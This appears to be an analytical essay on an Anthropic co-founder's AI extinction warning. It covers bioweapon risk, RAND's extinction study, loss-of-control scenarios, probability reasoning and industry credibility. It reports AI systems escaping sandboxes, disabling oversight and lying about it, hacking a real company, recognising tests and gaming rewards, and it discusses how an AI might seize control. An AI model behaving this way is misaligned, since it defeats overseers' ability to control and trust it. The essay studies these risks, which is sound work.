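Anthropic's safeguards keep most users from accessing these abilities, but they apply only to its own models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the model afterwards. Most specialised AI tools for biology are also open, and a survey of 375 of them found that only 3% had any safeguards.

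There is less evidence on the laboratory work. Researchers have used AI to design a heavily modified virus from scratch, but it infects bacteria, not people, and many AI designs fail when researchers build them.

### The biology prediction

Clark predicted that by November 2026 AI would be good enough at biology to be "highly relevant" both to science and to the possible spread of bioweapons. On that wording he was right. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells. Anthropic considers the weapons danger serious enough to restrict what ordinary customers can use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version of the model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks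 and passes them to another model, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

But this was an easy prediction. Most of it was already true in May, when AI companies had been adding biology safeguards for about a year, and nobody can measure "highly relevant". If Clark had predicted that AI would be able to replace expert weapons researchers, he would have been wrong by Anthropic's own assessment. His success therefore gives little reason to trust his harder forecasts, such as the one for December 2028.

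### Why killing everyone is harder than killing billions

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, studied whether such a weapon could kill everyone. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician on the report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

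They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They thought some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and subsequent cold even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and burning cities would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To kill everyone this way, an AI would have to organise production on that scale without anyone stopping it.

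Vermeer's team considered disease a plausible extinction threat. They thought that somebody could probably design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, and that AI could help spread them round the world quickly. But a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, and to reach that point the disease could spare only about one person in 1.7 million. Communities would also cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, so the attacker would have to find another way to kill them.

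Human misuse of AI is least convincing as an explanation of how the last survivors would die. A terrorist who releases a disease will probably die of it, or lose the means to go on killing once society collapses. Someone or something would then have to hunt down the people on remote islands. An AI might do it, but it would have to keep itself running and act without human help, and that would be a loss of control over AI.

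The RAND team concluded that an AI's attempt to kill everyone would fail unless the AI had four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that make the weapon, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running with nobody left to maintain it. The team also concluded that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but thought that somebody might plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

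RAND could not rule out AI killing everyone with disease or heat-trapping gases, and Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all. That supports Clark's word "plausible" if the word means only that no known fact makes the scenario impossible. Vermeer still opposes halting AI, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is so uncertain.

### An AI system that nobody can control

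The other chain begins with an AI much more capable than today's. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes the level that worries him as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can carry out projects lasting weeks on its own. This system would also have to pursue goals its makers did not intend and have the opportunity to act on them. People would have to fail to regain control, and everyone would have to die as a result.

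Clark expects AI to become very capable through recursive self-improvement. He has put the chance that AI will be able to do AI research unaided by the end of 2028 at over 60%. In the lecture he based his expectations on the trend in AI's performance and on how much work his colleagues were already handing to Claude. He had also used an AI system to search his newsletter's archive for work on automated AI research and turn the results into graphs for an essay on the subject. All of this is good evidence that AI speeds up research, but weaker evidence that AI will soon do it without people, because people were still choosing the directions and checking the results.

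METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since measured the speed-up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to confidential research, interviews and unreleased models. The central result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and saw no convincing sign of a major bottleneck in the coming year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

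Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Employees who used the best internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. But the models were improving only about twice as fast, so either the employees were exaggerating or most of the work they had sped up was not what limited progress.

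A twofold speed-up may still matter a lot if it compounds, because faster progress produces better AI researchers, which speed up progress further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She calls the extrapolation naive herself, and it does assume that no new obstacle appears. But people who expected obstacles have recently done badly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued in 2025 that large language models showed no sign of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

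Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Thezvi reports that the company said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. Clark's date of December 2028 now looks less bold than it did in May, but it may still be wrong, since nobody knows how hard it will be to automate the parts of research that people still do.

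### Wrong goals, and the chance to act on them

A highly capable AI is dangerous only if somebody uses it to do harm or it is misaligned. An AI can become misaligned because developers reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges but no better at being right. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. An AI agent that had always found a coin in the same place during training still went to that place after researchers moved the coin.

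These are small failures, and a system that works against humanity would be a large step beyond them. Anthropic's evidence on its own models is mixed. Anthropic (2026) called the risk from misalignment "very low" in its June system card, but raised it to "low" in September, after incidents involving models in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Mythos 5.2 then did much better than its predecessors at staying inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave the model more than 1,800 tasks, most of which could be solved only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of cases, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, Help Net Security reports.

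This is an improvement in test behaviour, and it counts against the idea that more capable models are bound to be less obedient. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better because it recognises the test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Its stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

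An AI's opportunity to act depends on the access people give it. A system that runs power stations or directs AI research could do a great deal of damage, far more than a chatbot that answers questions about train times. Competition gives companies a reason to grant more access, and Clark expects them to. He told his audience that the actions of "machines that we only lightly control" would increasingly determine the environment people live in.

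According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. In laboratory tests, models had switched off simulated oversight and then lied about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also lost track of long tasks and could not reliably carry out the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks to rent computers. The report covered research from before December 2025, and its finding about long tasks is already out of date. Business Today reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days while they built a prototype operating system. This shows that the model can sustain a long task, but not that it could hide from people trying to stop it.

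The International AI Safety Report describes disagreement among its experts about how likely a loss of control is. Some researchers consider even human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The argument about abilities has become somewhat weaker since 2025. The argument about monitoring is stronger, but it depends on people acting on what monitoring detects.

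### Whether losing control removes the difficulty

RAND asked how an AI could kill billions of people who were trying to survive. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, considers this the wrong question. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that an AI would take control first and would need to kill very few people to do so. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. Once in control, the group argues, an AI could kill everyone by any method and take as long as it liked. It could hire or deceive people to do the physical work, so it would not have to wait for capable robots.

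This weakens RAND's conclusion. Scattered communities are hard to kill in a sudden attack, but a ruler who controlled their food and power and had centuries to do it could kill them much more easily. The Observatory is also right that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

The Dutch example proves less than the Observatory suggests, because the Germans had an army in the country as well as bombers, and they lost control five years later. An AI would have to hold power indefinitely against people who had strong reasons to resist. One commenter objected that the essay changes the subject, since RAND had set out to study the means of extinction, and that the first step should have been to name a strategy that would work.

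Gaining control also wouldn't give an AI a motive to kill everyone. Conquerors usually want the people they conquer to keep working, and an AI that depended on human technicians for its electricity and chips would have the same reason to keep them alive. It might lose that reason once machines could do everything. Even then, it might keep people as people keep animals, or ignore them. But it could cause extinction without hating anyone, just as people have wiped out many species by taking over their land. Loss of control would therefore make extinction much easier to carry out, but whether extinction followed would depend on what the AI wanted, and nobody can test that in a system that doesn't exist yet. If people survived but never regained control, the result would be an existential catastrophe but not the extinction that Clark warned about.

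### How the probabilities multiply

The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its links, provided that each link's probability is conditional on the earlier links having held. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Condition | Probability if the conditions above it hold | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to overpower people | 80% | 80% |
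| Its goals are seriously wrong | 30% | 24% |
| People lose control and never regain it | 25% | 6% |
| Everyone dies | 30% | 1.8% |

None of these conditions is very improbable, but the chance that all of them hold is less than 1 in 50. The result also depends heavily on each entry. Someone who accepts the first three rows but agrees with the Existential Risk Observatory that extinction becomes easy after a loss of control might put 90% in the last row and get 5.4%.

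People often estimate the chance of each condition separately and multiply the results, which is correct only if the conditions are independent. They may not be, because one unknown fact can affect several of them. For example, controlling AI might be equally likely to turn out hard or easy, and three conditions might each have an 80% chance of holding if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each condition then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The chance that all three hold is actually the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, or 26%, so treating them as independent would understate the risk by more than half.

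The same mistake can exaggerate the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out misaligned and a 50% chance that people put AI in charge of critical systems. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both. But if misaligned systems misbehave visibly and frighten people, the chance that they are given that much power might be only 10%, compared with 90% for well-behaved systems. The chance of both is then only 5%. This applies to AI only if misalignment is visible early, so it matters a lot that models can recognise tests and could hide misalignment during them.

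Splitting a disaster scenario into more conditions can also make it look unlikely. If each condition has an 80% chance, the combined chance is about 11% for ten conditions and about 1% for 20. The later conditions in a long list often deserve higher probabilities than they get, because a world where the earlier ones have already been met is unusually dangerous.

A chain also covers only one route to extinction. If the biological route had a 0.2% probability and loss of control 1.8%, the chance of at least one happening would be at most 2%. It would be lower if the routes overlapped, for example if a misaligned AI used a disease. Routes nobody has thought of would add to the total. RAND's study examined three ways of killing everyone, so it could not have shown that the risk was zero even if it had ruled out all three.

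## How much weight a warning from an AI company deserves

Anyone judging these scenarios has to rely partly on people inside the AI companies, because they see new models first and hold most of the evidence. Those people also gain or lose money depending on what the public believes about AI. Some critics say company leaders exaggerate the danger because fear is good for business, while others say the leaders play it down.

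### The fear-mongering charge

Clark faced a charge of exaggeration seven months before he spoke at Oxford. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), the text of a speech to an AI conference in Berkeley, he described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and admitted to being "deeply afraid". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state laws that was damaging startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

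Regulatory capture happens when companies turn the rules for their industry to their own advantage. Sacks's theory is that frightened politicians will pass laws that a rich company can easily obey and a new competitor can't. One line of Clark's speech sounds a little like this, where he told his listeners that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". But he went on to ask for pressure on companies like his own to publish data about employment, users' mental health and misaligned systems, which would burden Anthropic too.

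Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, also complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to make law for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). By September 2026 President Trump had largely dismissed worries about AI as fear-mongering (Hallas, 2026, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*). That month a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. It linked Amodei to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money and takes AI risk seriously, and claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*). Sacks's post had accused Anthropic of using fear as a tactic, which doesn't fit very well with the memo's complaint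 about what Amodei and his circle supposedly believe.

A related suspicion is that the warnings are advertising. In July, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one expert's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were pure hype. Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, calls it "criti-hype" when critics accept a company's claims about its product and then demand protection from the product, which makes the claims more credible. *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto) argues that Anthropic's most persuasive lobbying tool was its Mythos model, which it described as a danger to national security and at first showed only to selected partners, including the government. The Trump administration, which had opposed any interference with AI, was soon drafting an order on reviewing new models. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that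 unless Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at the same extraordinary rate, the company can't afford to lose its place in what is effectively an oligopoly.

### Anthropic's reply, and what outsiders think

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) answered more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled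 companies.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim about startups, because a law that doesn't apply to small companies is unlikely to be meant to crush them, at least until they grow. The lost Chinese revenue is less convincing, because Amodei mentioned it while arguing for limits on chip exports to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Hardly anyone in this quarrel was neutral. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that has invested in it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's side, runs a rival AI company. Journalists with less at stake have mostly decided that the fear is genuine. After years of listening to corporate nonsense, Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill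 all humans* reports that its journalists spent months talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found them increasingly spooked. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) treats such warnings as both sincere concern and public relations.

Prospect's view seems right. A warning can be honest and still flatter the product. It can also cost the company money, which is hard to explain if the warning is simply marketing. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* asks why a company about to sell shares would tell everyone that its product might eliminate humanity, and compares this to a restaurant chain launching a burrito by describing what it will do to your intestines. Curi and Caputo reported that the attacks on Amodei worried investors shortly before the share offering.

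But even if Clark is sincere, he may be wrong. People who already feared AI had a reason to join a company that promised to build it carefully, so the widespread fear among its staff is partly a result of who applied.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

A researcher at Anthropic made the opposite charge, that company leaders understate the danger. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

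*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He also anticipated the suspicion that such warnings are marketing. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting their fear in private.

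Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

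On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). In an essay published the day before, Amodei had called for "pacing" AI but explained that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon, by contrast, had suggested that safety might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in charge of it.

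Coxon's claim about softened language is hard to check, because he named no executive and quoted no private conversation. It doesn't fit Amodei particularly well, since he had already told interviewers there was a 25% chance of things going very badly. Marks's remark about senior staff gives the claim some support, and a letter that over 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed in July gives it more. But the letter asked for tools to slow automated AI development, which people could want without expecting AI to kill them.

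Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he told the Wall Street Journal that he had found its efforts sincere, according to a Greek account of the interview, Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had come to think that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

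### The reaction

By 13 September the post had about 169 million views, including repeat views by the same people. Earlier resignations drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's from OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former Treasury minister in Britain wanted an international treaty on superintelligence.

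Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than his predecessors. Americans had turned against AI companies' data centres during the year, mostly over electricity prices, which made them more willing to think badly of the industry. He also suggests there was an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it and so repeat it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right.

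Many people distrusted the episode. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* found that Hubinger's post was widely seen as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. paddo reasonably answers that anyone who wants a resignation to be heard will talk to a newspaper beforehand, and that doing so has no bearing on what colleagues still at Anthropic then confirmed.

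Other critics complained that Coxon had revealed nothing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots, or a project that somebody could shut down. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that fear without evidence would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon was not a whistleblower, since he had disclosed no private information about either company. The criticism is fair. Coxon reported what people at AI companies believe, which is worth knowing, but he gave outsiders no new way to judge whether those beliefs are justified.

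The computer scientist Cal Newport was angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, AI agents that have hacking tools and few restrictions and run for days without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building these with almost no effect on their revenue. His proposal is more detailed than Coxon's, but he is guessing at what Hubinger meant. Hubinger wrote about superintelligence, and a company could give up hacking agents and still make its models smarter. Newport disagrees mainly because he doesn't believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own.

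### "Non-zero" in May, 10% in September

Clark's phrase would also cover Hubinger's figure. Clark's remark produced a few days of headlines, but Hubinger's helped start an argument among senators.

The number may have made the difference. A listener can easily dismiss "non-zero" but can compare 10% with other risks. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People inside an AI company, however, may use 10% to express little more than enormous uncertainty.

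But Hinton had been giving odds at least as high for years without comparable effect, so a number alone can't be enough to get that reaction. Hubinger also gave a ten-year timeframe, spoke of what "we" believe, and was backing up a man who had just quit. And over the summer, AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked real companies, which made the subject feel less like science fiction. Clark had none of this in May, when he was speaking as a company's head of public benefit in a lecture about planning for success.

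### Whether Clark has been consistent

In his October 2025 speech, Clark was afraid, but he was also optimistic about the speed of progress and about people's ability to align AI, although "success isn't certain". He did not mention extinction. He recalled a video game that he and Amodei had written about in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. An AI system steering a boat had learned that it could score more points by circling, crashing and catching fire than by finishing the race, and Amodei had said that this explained the safety problem.

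Four weeks after Oxford, on 17 June 2026, Clark appeared on Bloomberg's podcast Odd Lots. Co-host Joe Weisenthal asked whether he gave "a reasonable probability" to a misaligned AI literally killing every human. Clark answered "No", with a big "but". According to the edited transcript by thetranscriptdesk, he explained that the world needs the option to slow or pause AI if the evidence ever warrants it. It would be a reason to stop if each new model misbehaved a hundred times as often as the last, he said, but that hadn't happened, so he didn't worry about it today. When Weisenthal suggested that part of Clark's work was still meant to prevent an AI from killing everyone, Clark agreed.

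A few minutes later Clark said that everyone at the leading companies sees AI as a technology that could massively benefit the world, ruin it or cause extinction. His own main concern was people losing most of AI's benefits by handling it badly, as he thinks they did with nuclear power, rather than extinction.

These answers are compatible with the Oxford warning if Clark thinks the chance is real but small, and they are the best clue to the number he didn't give. They are harder to reconcile with his colleagues' views. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, a co-founder should be among the most worried people at Anthropic, and Hubinger's figure surely counts as "a reasonable probability". Perhaps Clark disagrees with them, or perhaps he was doing what Coxon described. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share offering that month, and many of the podcast's listeners work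 in finance. He may also have been answering a narrower question than Weisenthal asked, since all his reasons concerned the systems that existed in June.

By September Clark had become more specific. He told NPR that the threat to the world was not here yet but that there had been "warning shots", and cited a group of OpenAI's agents that escaped a test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Asked to imagine something worse, he described agents trying to take down the internet. That would be dreadful but would leave most people alive.

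In October, Clark gave a lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). He mentioned "potentially great peril" and then concentrated on the benefits. In his introduction to the printed text, he promised to write more about the risks in later issues and said he was trying to be clear about his own "culpability".

Clark's basic view has hardly changed over the year. He thinks AI is improving very fast, that nobody fully understands it, and that it will probably go well if people are careful. But his emphasis has changed with the audience. He talked to AI researchers about fear, told podcast listeners "No", and talked to bankers about cures and growth. This gives some support to Coxon's charge but less to Sacks's, because someone using fear to obtain regulation would be unlikely to devote a lecture to the world's financial policymakers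 to the advantages of AI.

### How to weigh an interested witness

A warning is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to give it when the danger exists than when it doesn't. An alarm that rings every night is no evidence of a burglar, even on a night when there is one.

If you start with a 5% belief that AI will kill everyone unless companies change course, and you think an executive in Clark's position is 1.5 times as likely to issue a warning if this is true as if it is false, a warning should raise your 5% to about 7.3%. Out of 10,000 worlds like ours, the danger would be real in 500. If the executive gives a warning in, say, 60% of those worlds and 40% of the other 9,500, there would be 300 worlds with a warning and a real danger, and 3,800 with a warning but no such danger. The danger would therefore be real in 300 of the 4,100 worlds with a warning, or about 7.3%.

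Only the ratio of 60% to 40%, which is 1.5, affects the result. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and the warning multiplies those odds by 1.5, giving 1.5 to 19. The table shows the result for other ratios and starting probabilities.

| How many times as likely the warning is if the danger is real | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.15% | 7.3% | 27% |
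| 3 | 0.3% | 14% | 43% |
| 10 | 1% | 34% | 71% |

If Sacks were right and Anthropic would issue the same warnings however safe AI was, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and everyone could ignore the warnings. They still wouldn't be evidence that AI is safe, because a person with a motive to say something may be saying it because it is true.

Counting every warning separately would also overstate the evidence. Four independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 5% probability to 21%. But Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked for the same company, saw much of the same evidence and presumably discussed it with each other. If they are wrong, they are probably wrong for the same reasons, so their agreement should raise the probability by much less.

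A warning deserves more weight if the speaker has something to lose by giving it. Forlini notes that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, though paddo reports that he had joined only in July and left before any of them vested. If so, he gave up a future fortune rather than one he already owned, but few people do even that for a stunt. Hubinger publicly criticised his employer's readiness just before it went to investors. Clark had much less to lose from his Oxford warning, because talking about risk is his job and a company has about the least to lose from a warning that doesn't say how large the chance is.

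A warning is also more credible if the person held the view before they could profit from it. Clark was writing about the misbehaving boat in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent his worry to sell Claude. This is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, because the example involved only a badly designed score in a racing game.

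A speaker helps most by giving details that outsiders can check, because listeners then have to take less on trust. The Hugging Face attack is a good example, since outside researchers investigated it as well as OpenAI. But when Clark told NPR that Anthropic had slowed down "multiple times", he didn't say what it had slowed, when, or for how long. To his credit, he acknowledged that "we don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying".

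By these standards, Clark's half-sentence at Oxford should barely change anyone's estimate of the extinction risk. His account of how much work Claude now does at Anthropic deserves more weight, because METR has since been inside the company and found much of that account to be true.

### Why he builds what he fears

Clark justifies continuing to develop AI partly by pointing to competitors. On Odd Lots he estimated that China was six to twelve months behind, and said that losing to it would mean losing a huge share of the future global economy. He told NPR that if one company slowed down, the others would still be under pressure. He also considers it Anthropic's duty to study the most advanced technology and tell the world what it finds. He doubts that safety has to require much sacrifice, since car makers sell cars that are both fast and safe.

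His critics think the company makes the race worse. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried, but argues that by building AI, the most worried company makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. Coxon objected to the arrogance of a private company taking such a gamble for everyone. Sacks has pointed out that a company afraid of its own unreleased models can slow down without asking permission. Newport suspects an ideology in which superintelligence will either save or destroy the world and its builders are something like prophets. Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, said instead that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

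None of this makes the warning false, because a person can be right about a danger and still contribute to it. But Clark's continued work on AI suggests he doesn't think it will probably kill everyone, since few people would keep building something they thought would probably kill their children.

His argument about competitors is sound but incomplete. If others would build the same systems at the same speed, Anthropic would achieve little by stopping. But Anthropic is now one of the leaders, and the others are also racing against it. A company needs to be near the front to study dangerous models and warn people about them, but whether it needs to lead is less clear. The prospect of losing a share of the global economy is a commercial reason to lead, not a safety reason.

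The size of the risk matters most here. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, faster medical research could easily justify the risk. At 10%, the benefits would have to be extraordinary, and a lead over China would be worthless if everyone died. Clark told Weisenthal that he did not consider the probability reasonable, so he can defend his choice on his own terms. Hubinger's choice is harder to defend. He could say that someone will build superintelligence anyway and that his work on alignment makes it less likely to kill us, but that defence depends on the work succeeding, and he has said that it is not clearly on track.

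## Whether people are in denial about AI progress

Clark's charge that much of the world is in denial should be easier to check than his warning about extinction, because it is mostly about what AI can already do. But "denial" can mean several things. Some people don't know what current AI systems can do. softanimalsiyer has friends who dismiss AI because its pictures showed hands with three fingers when they first tried it. Others know what AI can do but expect it to stop improving soon. Others accept that it will keep improving but act as if it won't. And some people have studied the same evidence as Clark but disagree with him about what follows from it, which isn't denial.

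In his published text, Clark mostly criticizes people for not knowing what AI can already do and for expecting its progress to plateau. Near the end, he also warns against inaction. He leaves little room for disagreement. He argues that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology", which some serious scholars dispute, and then offers his audience a choice between exploring the future and retreating from the present.

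Clark had been more generous to outsiders a year earlier. In March 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen told him about an event in New York where five eminent people did not know what AGI meant (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as a person). In the transcript, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Clark replies that he himself has "consistently underestimated AI progress". He had corrected himself by writing down predictions and seeing them fail, and he saw no reason why anyone outside an AI company would do that. The only way he had found to convince people was to show them AI working in their own field. This account attributes outsiders' misjudgment to a lack of feedback rather than to denial.

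### The graph Clark showed

Clark's main evidence of progress was a graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI, according to its *Overview*. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score nearly 100%, and a simple average across benchmarks would be unfair because few models have taken every test.

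The solution in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A model's expected score on a benchmark, from 0 to 1, is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it.

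The slope determines how suddenly models go from failing a test to passing it. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. So the same steady progress can look slow to someone watching one test and sudden to someone watching another.

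The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores mean anything. The table shows some of the models that have led the index.

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 173.4 |

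Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and has risen by about 14 points a year since then. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-5.5 Pro led when Clark spoke. The figure for Fable 5.2 comes from thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, which puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second with 169.8. Epoch fitted its trend to models released up to June, and that line reaches about 168 in early November, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore four or five months ahead of the line but still within the range. So far, the highest score has not plateaued since May.

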